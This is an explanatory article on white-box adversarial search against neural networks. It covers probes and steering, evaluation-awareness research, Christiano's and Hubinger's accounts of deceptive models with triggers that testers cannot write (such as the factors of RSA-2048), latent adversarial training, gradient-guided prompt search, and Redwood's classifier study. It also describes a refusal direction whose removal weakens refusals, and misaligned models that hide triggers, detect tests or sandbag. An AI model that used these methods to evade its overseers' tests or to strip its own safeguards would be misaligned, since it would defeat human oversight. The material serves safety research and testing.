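# Adversarial search with access to a neural network's activations

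## What is an activation, and what can a tester with access to it do?

Adversarial search is the deliberate search for situations in which an AI model behaves badly. The person or program doing the search, called a red-teamer, tries to make the model fail in testing before it fails in use. Many red-teamers can only send text to a language model, look at the reply and try something else. But a neural network produces its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate results are called activations. A red-teamer who controls the computer running the model can stop the calculation at any step and read the activations, or overwrite them and let the calculation continue.

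### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in 2024. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin".

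The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these vectors.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Attention allows the vector at the last word, "is", to hold information about Dallas. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation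 to get the next one.

An activation is a number that a unit inside the network computes while the network processes an input. The activations of one layer together form a vector. Weights are the multipliers used in these computations. They stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −1 that receives the numbers 2 and 1 computes the activation 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

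Real networks have too many activations to read by eye. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. Counting one vector per layer, it has 437,248 activations for each token, or about 437 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

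A gradient measures how much a result changes relative to a small change in one of the numbers used to compute it. In the small unit above, raising the first input from 2 to 2.1 raises the activation from 5 to 5.3, so the gradient with respect to that input is 3. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the activation to 5.2, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 2. A single backward pass through a network computes a gradient for every number in it. Training uses the gradients for the weights to shift each weight slightly in the direction that makes the right output more likely. A tester can keep the weights fixed and use the gradients for the input or the activations to find which change would push the model furthest toward the behaviour under investigation.

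### Directions, probes and steering

To answer the Dallas prompt, a person has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found a group of internal features that represented Texas and fed into the answer. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they reran the original prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on, the model answered "Sacramento". Most cases are not this clear, and the researchers estimate that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

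A concept such as "Texas" often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of activations that rises and falls with the concept. It seldom corresponds to a single unit, because most units respond to several unrelated things. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation vector from another. Suppose a layer has only three units, and its average activation vector is (1, 5, 6) on prompts that look like tests and (1, 2, 2) on ordinary prompts. The difference is (0, 3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8).

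This direction can serve as a probe, a small classifier that works on activations. To score a new prompt, the tester multiplies its activations by the direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. A prompt with activations (2, 4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The average test prompt scores 7.8 and the average ordinary prompt 2.8, so the probe classifies the new prompt as a test. Other probes use a direction fitted statistically to labelled examples, but compute scores in much the same way.

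A tester can also use the direction to change the activation, which is called steering. Adding five times the direction to the ordinary average (1, 2, 2) gives (1, 5, 6), the average for a test, and the later layers then compute as if the prompt had looked like a test. Subtracting the direction moves the activation the opposite way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction of this kind. When researchers removed that direction, the model refused harmful instructions less often and kept its general abilities.

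*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) applied both techniques to the concept "this is a test". It reused 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used for the same purpose in 2025. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Averaging the differences in activation at the last token gave a direction that distinguished honesty-test questions from real users' conversations in six openly available models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The signal was therefore moderate, and at some layers it vanished or reversed. Honesty tests and user chats also differ in style, which may account for part of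 the separation.

The models' written answers revealed much less. A second language model graded the answers for signs that the writer knew it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of them, and the probe's score on a prompt hardly predicted the grade. The information also tends to be present well before the output. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, across 35 open models, the best layer for telling tests from deployment was a median of 46% of the way through the network.

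A probe alone shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering can test whether it does. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations toward the test side, the average grade for stated awareness rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. Pushing hard also caused failures, and one model returned empty answers at some strengths. A change in behaviour under steering may therefore reflect the concept or just damage to the model's calculation.

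### The levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides a tester's access into three grades. Black-box access allows queries, grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and further training. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks, defines a white-box attack by what the attacker knows, including the training data. Searching a model depends more on what the tester can do to it than on what the tester knows about its history. In practice, access also has more than three grades.

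The lowest level of access is querying, where the tester writes an input and reads the output. The tester can automate this with programs that generate and vary thousands of prompts, and each attempt gives a yes-or-no result.

A tester who sees output probabilities can measure how likely a prompt is to work, even when the model refuses it. Suppose a model would comply with one prompt once in a hundred attempts and with another once in ten thousand. If the tester tries each prompt once, the model will probably refuse both, and the tester can't tell from the refusals which prompt is better. With the probabilities, the tester can see that the first prompt is a hundred times more likely to work and build on it.

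A tester can use gradients to choose which changes to the input to try. A prompt of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, allows about two million single-token substitutions. Someone limited to queries has to try them one at a time, whereas one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the effect of every substitution. Several black-box methods in effect use many queries to reconstruct gradients, as Casper and colleagues point out. With images, the tester can follow the gradient directly because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so with text the gradient is only a guide to which substitutions to try.

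Reading activations makes probes possible, and with them questions that outputs answer poorly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. Sample conversations can never rule this out. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to tailor its answers to. (The failure of one particular probe is weaker than that, since another might succeed.)

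A tester who can also change activations can steer the model, or run a program that searches for an internal change that produces the bad behaviour. A tester who can change the weights can do still more, usually by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that the developer's safety training had suppressed, but the resulting model differs somewhat from the one users will get.

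These steps do not always come in this order. A company can offer fine-tuning through an online interface without revealing any weights, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places it at the same level as access to log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. Most searches that need a model's internals could run with this access.

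### Average-case and worst-case performance

Developers usually train and test a model for average performance over a large collection of examples. This is the right measure when errors are independent and each does little harm. Worst-case performance is how the model behaves on the input where it behaves worst. For some uses this matters more, and a high average score gives little assurance of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm.

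The two measures differ partly because safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model fails at random on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. At a billion queries a day, it fails about a thousand times daily.

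Failures that occur only under a specific condition are worse, because a larger test of the same kind may not reveal them. A model might write sound code except when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the trigger. If the phrase never comes up in testing, the measured failure rate is zero however long testing continues. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that, in general, an average-case guarantee holds only as long as the inputs in use resemble those in training. Testers have to search for the exceptions, and they can't try every input. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) calls the number of possible inputs "beyond hyper-astronomically large". Red-teamers therefore rely on heuristics about where failures are likely.

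In adversarial training, a red-teamer searches for inputs on which the model fails, the developer trains the model to behave well on those inputs, and the two repeat the cycle on the updated model. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this method to a classifier meant to filter out text in which somebody gets injured. The human adversaries had a software tool to help them find passages that the classifier missed. The method generally needs an example of a failure to correct it, so which failures it can correct depends on what the search finds.

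### Two things to search for

A tester with full access can choose what to search over. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the two options side by side. Cut the network at some layer, and let *f* be everything before the cut and *g* everything after it. An input *x* produces the activations *f*(*x*), and these produce the output *g*(*f*(*x*)). A loss *L* measures how far the output is from the desired one, *y*. Input search looks for a change δ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible:

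maximise *L*( *g*( *f*(*x* + δ) ), *y* ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Activation search moves the same change to the other side of *f*:

maximise *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + δ ), *y* ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The perturbation budget ε is the maximum size of the change. For text, "*x* + δ" is shorthand for a prompt with some words replaced or added.

The formulas differ only in the position of one bracket, but a successful input search produces a text that any user could type, while a successful activation search produces a list of numbers that only someone with access to the network's interior can insert. The list of numbers is usually easier to find. Casper explains why a tester would want it by comparison with construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times the greatest load they expect. The comparison is imperfect because such a load could occur, whereas the early layers of a network cannot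 produce every possible vector, so an activation search may find an internal state that no text would cause.

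## Why is finding a triggering input harder than showing that the behaviour is possible?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, began explaining why text that triggers bad behaviour can be much harder to find than an internal state that leads to it. Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn later turned the idea into proposals for searching a model's internals.

### The cost of the next failure

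Christiano focused on malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something bad, and set aside benign ones, in which the model is merely incompetent. He counted a self-driving car's crash as a tragic but acceptable failure, and a deliberate attempt by the car to cover up the crash as unacceptable. He expected unacceptable behaviour to be easy to recognise and easy for a model to avoid. For example, getting better at chess does not make it harder for a program to avoid murdering its opponent. Even with a reliable judge of what is unacceptable, adversarial training needs an adversary that can find the inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and Christiano thought finding them was the hard part.

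Suppose the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a year-long search would find the 24th failure, which takes 16.8 million seconds, but not the 25th, which takes 33.6 million. With a thousand times as much computing power, the search would reach the 34th failure in the same year, a gain of ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Ordinary use also reveals failures, and it covers more situations than testing does. On the same assumption, if users put a model into a million times as many situations as its testers did, they reach about the 44th failure, including twenty that the testers never saw.

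The doubling is an assumption made for illustration. If each failure took only 10% longer to find than the one before, a year's search would reach the 181st, and a thousandfold increase in computing power would add 72 more. As long as the search time grows by a fixed percentage with each failure, multiplying the computing power by a given factor adds only a fixed number of failures.

### Conditions that are easy to check and hard to meet

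Access to a model's internals makes a triggering input easier to find. Christiano described a model that predicts whether each input could have come up in training, and misbehaves only when the input definitely could not have. The outputs alone give a searcher almost no information about what would trigger the misbehaviour, but someone who can read the activations might discover which features the model treats as signs of training, and then write an input without them.

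Christiano's next example rules this out. RSA-2048, a number from a public factoring contest, is the product of two large primes and has 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). A model could behave well until its input contains those two primes, and then behave badly. Even if testers understood this model perfectly, and so knew what would trigger the bad behaviour and what the model would do, they couldn't write the input, because nobody knows the factors.

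Finding a number's factors can be much harder than checking them. Checking that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding them by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. The gap widens enormously as the numbers grow. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors in September 2026 to factor RSA-896, a number of 896 binary digits and the current record. On 1 December 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unbroken and estimated that factoring it with the best known method for ordinary computers is about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896.

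The factors may nevertheless become public while a model is in use. Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, calculates that a quantum computer with about 23,000 cat qubits could find them in a little over three days. Such a machine is a long way off, since the largest number that quantum hardware has factored with Shor's algorithm is 21. But a model still in use when the factors are found can be triggered if they appear in its input even once, whereas a search that ends before deployment has to find the factors itself.

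The RSA example, which Christiano called silly, shows that understanding a trigger is different from being able to produce one. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger generalised it to any condition that is easier to check than to meet. If α(x) is the statement that input x meets the condition, then in the RSA case α(x) is true when x contains the factors. A deceptive model is one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue something else later. Such a model would benefit from making its bad behaviour depend on a condition like this, because adversarial training could not produce an input that meets it, but one might eventually occur in the world.

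A more ordinary example is a model, trained on a lot of web text, that could behave well until the year is 2030. If the model checks only for the number, a tester can easily catch it by typing "2030" at the top of a prompt. If it infers the date from the events its input mentions, the tester would have to invent several years of news, and the model might detect that the news was made up.

With RSA-2048, the tester knows that a triggering input exists because mathematicians have shown that the number is not prime. Hubinger's other example in 2019 was a model triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and at the time nobody knew whether such a proof was possible. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which a computer can check step by step. *An Anthropic mathematician just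 solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. A model built in 2019 to respond to such a proof would have passed every input search for seven years, but it could now be triggered.

A tester may discover the condition that makes a model misbehave without knowing whether any input can meet it. For example, the function SHA-512 turns any text into a string of 512 binary digits, and a model could misbehave only on a text for which all 512 are zero. Cryptographers expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. Computing the digits for a given text takes a tiny fraction of a second, but finding a text that gives all zeros by trial would take around 2⁵¹² attempts.

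### A trigger of four tokens

A trigger can be hard to find without any deep mathematics. Suppose a network has a hidden unit that switches on only when the prompt begins with four particular tokens in the right order, and that the network misbehaves whenever the unit is on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000⁴ = 6.25 × 10¹⁸ possible openings. A tester who tries a million of them a second needs about 200,000 years to get through them all. (If the four tokens could stand anywhere in the prompt, the search would be far easier, because a single prompt of a thousand tokens contains about 41 billion sets of four.)

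Finding part of the trigger doesn't help a tester find the rest. Suppose a unit detects a four-token trigger by adding 1 for each correct token, subtracting 3.5, and outputting zero if the result is negative. The result is −3.5 with no correct tokens and −0.5 with three, so the unit outputs zero in both cases. It outputs 0.5 only when all four tokens are correct. When the result is negative, a small change to the input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is also zero. The tester therefore can't tell from the model's reply or the gradient that three of the four tokens are right.

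The search is hard almost entirely because a partly correct guess gives the tester no signal. If each correct token made the bad behaviour slightly more likely, the tester could find the four tokens one at a time. That would take at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 attempts, or a fifth of a second at a million attempts per second.

The tester can instead keep the prompt fixed and switch units on directly. A network with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 in total. Switching on each one in turn, at the same million runs a second, takes 0.13 seconds, and one of those runs produces the bad behaviour.

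The tester now knows that the network contains a switch and which unit it is, but the experiment doesn't show what the four tokens are or whether anyone will ever type them. They might be the start of a headline from next year, or a string of fragments that no person would write.

After finding the unit, the tester could read the sum inside it before the cut-off is applied. That sum rises by 1 with every correct token, so the tester could use it to recover the trigger, even though the output doesn't show this progress. This works because the unit's condition is a simple count. By contrast, finding a unit that responds to the factors of RSA-2048 would not bring anyone closer to the factors.

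### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano responded to the RSA case by relaxing the adversary's task. The adversary may describe an input on which the model misbehaves, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Adversarial training that accepts pseudo-inputs is called relaxed adversarial training.

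A similar idea is standard in verification, which tries to prove that no bad input exists. In the worst case, such a proof must check every possible input, which is as unmanageable as the search. Christiano observed that the proof can be much shorter if it covers a larger and simpler set of attacks, including some that no real input could carry out. Suppose one unit in a network outputs *x*, another outputs 1 − *x*, and an alarm goes off if they add up to 2. For every real input they add up to 1, but an adversary who can set each unit separately to any value from 0 to 1 can set both to 1 and trigger the alarm. This relaxed search is easier because it ignores how the two units depend on each other, which is also why it finds a failure that no real input can cause. If the adversary could not trigger the alarm even with this freedom, that would prove that no real input can trigger it.

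Ordinary verification also needs an exact definition of failure, and nobody can write one for a concept like "harmful advice". Relaxed adversarial training replaces the definition with an overseer, a person or system that judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in a described situation.

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must still be reasonably easy for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if there are any. The second is easier to meet when the adversary has more freedom, but the first rules out descriptions that would make acceptable behaviour impossible for any model. "An input that contains X" is allowed, because a good model can still behave well when it sees X. A description that asks for inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone is not allowed,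 because the bad behaviour is part of the description.

Hubinger formulated this as a training procedure. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, which in the simplest case means a person who can consult the model. The overseer first identifies a pseudo-input that is particularly likely to lead the model to an unacceptable action. It then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably given that pseudo-input, and if so, training penalises the model.

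He then replaced the ban on unfair descriptions with a weighting. For a model *M* and a pseudo-input α, the penalty becomes

P( α(*x*) ) × P( *M* behaves unacceptably on *x*, given α(*x*) ),

where *x* is an input that the model receives in deployment. The first factor is the chance that a situation of this kind arises, and the second is the chance that the model misbehaves if it does. With some invented numbers:

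| Pseudo-input | Chance that an input fits | Chance of bad behaviour if it fits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| Comes from 2030 or later | 1 in 5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 5 million |
| Would make the model want to kill everyone | 1 in a trillion | 1 | 1 in a trillion |

The date's penalty is 200 times that of the factors, even though the model always misbehaves on the factors and almost never does on the date. The unfair description no longer needs a special rule because it is unlikely to arise, which makes its penalty small.

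The product cannot exceed the model's true rate of unacceptable behaviour, since it counts only the failures that fit one description. It equals the true rate when the description covers every failure. The descriptions "any input at all" and "an input on which the model is unacceptable" both do this, but they leave the overseer with the original problem of estimating how often the model fails. A useful pseudo-input describes a situation narrow enough for the overseer to judge what the model would do in it.

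That judgement is difficult because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write. Hubinger gave two reasons why it might still be possible. A condition that the model cannot detect cannot change its behaviour, so the overseer has to consider only the conditions that the model checks for. The overseer can also use the model, so it should be able to recognise every condition that the model can.

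The burden of proof also helps the adversary. Hubinger's overseer starts out uncertain about any model and approves only those it understands well enough to rule out bad behaviour, so the adversary only has to show that failure is plausible. Even a good model must therefore be transparent enough to be approved. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition of the scheme, and no tools in 2019 could meet it.

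### Editing the model's state

Christiano had another reason to expect a model's internals to reveal the behaviour. Training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that do something on the training data. A failure that requires intelligence therefore has to use machinery that already runs during training, under conditions that redirect it to a different purpose. In the RSA case, the model has to check every prompt for the factors, including training prompts, which never contain them. The tester can't supply a prompt that contains the factors, but may be able to find where the network stores the result of the check and change it.

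In 2022, Jermyn proposed a way to do this called latent adversarial training. It involves the model being trained, which he called the Agent, and a second system, the Surgeon. The Surgeon edits the Agent's activations partway through its computation, for instance by adding 5 to one of them, and the Agent finishes the computation from the altered state. Training then adjusts the Agent's weights so that it behaves well despite the edit. Jermyn compared the edits to intrusive thoughts, which a person can have without acting on them.

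If the Agent misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the Surgeon can show that the misbehaviour is possible without solving the puzzle. It needs to find a switch somewhere in the middle of the network that makes the Agent misbehave when flipped. Jermyn suspected that deception would begin in roughly this form, as a small circuit that detects training and is connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour.

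The Surgeon could choose its edits by following the gradient, or by trying random changes and keeping the most damaging ones. Jermyn wanted it to be much simpler than the Agent, closer to the testing programs that feed random data into an application until it crashes. A complicated Surgeon might have aims of its own and could use its edits to train the Agent to serve them. The Surgeon also needs limits on where it can edit and how large the edits can be, since it could otherwise force any model to produce a forbidden word by editing the last layer.

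An edit has one advantage over a pseudo-input: the Surgeon can run the network from the altered state and observe the result, whereas the overseer of a pseudo-input has to predict what the model would do. But the Surgeon may find that adding 5 to unit 80,214 causes a harmful reply without learning what situation, if any, that edit corresponds to.

In Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested an experiment for a capable model that knows it is misaligned and is waiting for a chance to act against its developers. To avoid getting caught, the model has to distinguish a real opportunity from one that testers have staged. It might look for inconsistencies in the information it receives, or for failed checksums, which are short codes used to detect altered data. Testers may never build a fake situation that passes every check. But if they can find how the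 model represents the outcome of its checks, they can induce what Shulman called a "hallucination" that the checks have passed, and then see whether the forbidden behaviour follows.

Using the kind of steering described earlier to subtract the "this is a test" direction from a model's activations is a crude version of this experiment. Because the edit has a known meaning, a tester who sees bad behaviour under it learns something about when the model would misbehave, as well as that it can. How much the tester learns depends on whether the direction really represents what the tester thinks it does.

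Shulman also wanted the model to help with the search. Testers can ask it to think of circumstances in which a copy of itself would lie or insert a backdoor into a program, and which changes to the network might produce the relevant hallucination. They then run the experiments and reward the model for suggestions that work. A misaligned model might make poor suggestions on purpose. Shulman thought this relatively unlikely when training directly rewards good ones, though he wanted researchers to test for it. A successful experiment shows the bad behaviour directly, but after a failed one, testers can't tell whether the model is harmless or proposed the wrong edit.

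### When the internal search is no easier

Some people disagreed with Jermyn's claim that the Surgeon has the easier job. One commenter on the proposal saw no reason why choosing the right changes to an internal state should be easier than finding the right input. Others pointed out that a network could carry out the instruction "misbehave if RSA-2048 has been factored" in a form so obscure that no practical analysis would detect it. In general, checking whether two circuits compute the same thing takes a great deal of computation.

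How long it takes to search the activations depends on how the network stores the condition that triggers the misbehaviour. In the four-token example, a single unit served as the switch. If the network instead misbehaves only when two particular units are on together, there are about 8.6 billion pairs to try, which takes nearly two and a half hours at a million pairs a second. If the switch consists of three units, the search takes about 12 years. With four, it takes about 390,000 years, roughly twice as long as the search for the four tokens.

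A limit on the size of each edit can cause the same problem. A network might mark the presence of the factors with one very large activation. A Surgeon limited to small changes could not set that activation directly, and would have to adjust many earlier activations that feed into it. If those earlier activations encode the digits of the factors, imitating them could be as hard as factoring the number. One remedy is to limit the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon can make a few large changes or many small ones.

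The main reply to the objection is that ordinary training does little to make a network scatter or disguise its switches. To hide something in its activations deliberately, a network would have to be able to monitor and control them, and training does not normally teach it to do either. Researchers have also found recognisable concepts inside many kinds of network, which would be surprising if networks tended to encrypt their computations. Testers therefore rarely have to try combinations of units blindly. They can look for a direction that tracks the condition, or use the gradient to find activations that have some effect on their own.

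This reply does not cover networks designed to resist inspection, such as one with a backdoor that an attacker has protected with cryptography, or models that have learned to conceal their own reasoning. Jermyn conceded the second exception and wanted to use the Surgeon from the start of training, before a model could become deceptive. One reader of his proposal worried that this might itself teach the model to keep its switches just beyond the Surgeon's reach. Whether the internal search is easier therefore depends on how a particular network arranges its computation, whereas the factors of RSA-2048 are equally hard to find whichever network they trigger.

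## How do testers use a network's internals to find real inputs?

Most failures don't depend on factoring a 617-digit number, and for many of them testers can find an actual text or image that causes the failure. The network's internals help narrow the search. A program can use gradients to choose which words to swap, and a person can use them to choose which words to rewrite. A program can also construct an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, which may reveal what the unit responds to. In each case, the tester can check the result by giving the input to the unaltered model.

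### Swapping words by gradient

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a search program called ARCA and reports tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two language models that are small by current standards.

The tester first turns the target behaviour into a score, φ(*x*, *o*), for a prompt *x* and an output *o*. If the target is a particular name, the score is 1 when the output is that name and 0 otherwise. This score alone gives the search nothing to follow, because almost every prompt leads to some other output and scores 0. ARCA therefore adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted output, and maximises

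φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. If a new word raises the chance of the name from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the logarithm rises from −13.8 to −9.2 and the program keeps the word, even though the model still prints something else.

ARCA changes the prompt one token at a time. At each position, it uses gradients to rank the possible replacements, runs the model only on the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing 50 candidates takes a thousandth of the runs needed to try every token. ARCA cycles through the prompt until the model gives the wanted output or the search reaches a set limit.

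Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that each token's vector has only two entries. The current token is (1, 0), and the gradient of the score at that token is (2, −1). To estimate the gain from a replacement, the program subtracts the old vector from the new one, multiplies the result by the gradient entry by entry, and adds the products. The last column gives invented values for what happens when the model actually runs:

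| Candidate | Vector | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| B | (1, −2) | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 1) | −3 | 2 |

If the program tests the two candidates with the best estimates, it rejects A and keeps B. It never tests D, which would have been better.

The estimates go wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping a token changes the whole vector at once. An image search could move from (1, 0) to (1.02, −0.01), compute a new gradient there, and take another small step, but no token has the vector (1.02, −0.01). ARCA reduces the error by averaging gradients computed at several random tokens, so the estimate depends less on the current token.

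Testers can also get around the problem by treating text as continuous. A method called GBDA represents each position in the prompt as a blend of tokens, say 60% one and 40% another, and adjusts the proportions smoothly. It then picks the token with the largest share at each position. However, a blend may produce the behaviour when none of its tokens would.

Jones and colleagues compared ARCA with GBDA and with AutoPrompt, an older method that swaps tokens using only the gradient at the current one. They used each method to search for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with a given toxic comment. For comments three tokens long, all three methods failed more often than they succeeded, though some comments may have no prompt that produces them. Among comments for which at least one method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. ARCA did better with the names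 of the 100 US senators, finding a prompt in 72% of attempts on GPT-2.

Many of the prompts were gibberish. Adding a term to the score that rewards likely text, and fixing the first few words, produced more readable ones. Some of these revealed ordinary mistakes. For example, GPT-2 completed a prompt about Oklahoma's senator with John Cornyn, who represented Texas.

The search is useful only to the extent that its score is accurate. When the researchers used a neural network to classify outputs as toxic or not, ARCA found texts that were classified as toxic but were not. They replaced the network with a cruder measure that adds up a toxicity rating for each word, which left the search fewer errors to exploit.

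Prompts found with full access to one model sometimes work on another. In one test, GPT-3 gave toxic replies to 20 of a sample of 100 prompts that had produced toxic comments from GPT-2. A tester who can only query a model may therefore be able to search for prompts on a smaller, open model and then try them on the first.

None of this helps when the gradient is zero, as it was for the four-token trigger that gave no sign of partial success. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle, published by the trading firm Jane Street, built around a similar network that output 0 for almost every input. The designers made sure nobody could find the exception by working backwards from the output with gradients, so solvers had to work out what the network computed.

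### People with better tools

In 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research had people direct the search in the study introduced earlier, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier was then meant to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury. Redwood used a missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe and wanted to know whether adversarial training could make such misses extremely rare.

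A fully automatic search was a poor fit for this task, because a program that swaps words until the classifier's injury score falls may have removed the injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, made this point in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that if Redwood had had a program that could tell whether the injury was still there, it should have used that program as the classifier.

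Redwood therefore hired contractors to write passages that contained an injury but scored below 0.05 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. In one successful passage, a character insists on being fine, and a friend replies that the hand they are looking at is the only one left.

At first the contractors had only the score to guide them. Redwood then gave them existing violent passages to rewrite and a tool that used the size of the gradient at each token to highlight the words most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible substitutes, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor had to find a substitute that lowered the score but kept the injury in the passage.

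Redwood trained the classifier on the results in three rounds. The training data included 1,492 passages that contractors had written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases that GPT-3 produced from such passages, and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool. Redwood then timed how long contractors took to find a new failure, with these average results in minutes and 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
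|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to defeat the classifier, and the tool cut that time by 35% to 41%. With the tool, a contractor could defeat the adversarially trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than a contractor without the tool needed to defeat the original classifier.

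It is unclear how much of the tool's benefit came from access to the network's internals, because only the highlighting used gradients and Redwood did not measure its effect separately. The menu of substitutes needed only the classifier's exact score and a separate language model. Contractors without the tool could already see that score, which many outside testers could not.

Random testing did not reveal the improvement from adversarial training, even though the classifiers differed by a factor of two under deliberate attack. Redwood collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifiers from before, during and after adversarial training each missed two or three of those. They missed so few partly because they were strict enough to reject about a quarter of the harmless passages too.

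Redwood later said its first public account of the project had been too positive. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP interview. Training had helped against the kinds of attack it included, but he thought other attacks would probably still work. After the study came out, a team member used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies suddenly and gruesomely. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%.

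Redwood offered several explanations for why the result wasn't stronger. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline injuries, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites rather than the injuries themselves. It was also a small model that often misinterpreted text. Its failures were benign in Christiano's terms, whereas Ziegler wanted to study failures that could not happen by accident. Redwood thought better training choices might have given a stronger result, so it did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

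### Building an input that activates a unit

Feature synthesis constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. For an image network, the program starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them along the gradient to raise the activation. For the small unit described earlier, with weights 3 and −1 and inputs limited to between 0 and 1, this produces the input (1, 0) and an activation of 3. For a unit in a large network, it may produce a picture of whatever the unit detects. A tester can study a direction in the same way by raising the probe's score instead of a single activation.

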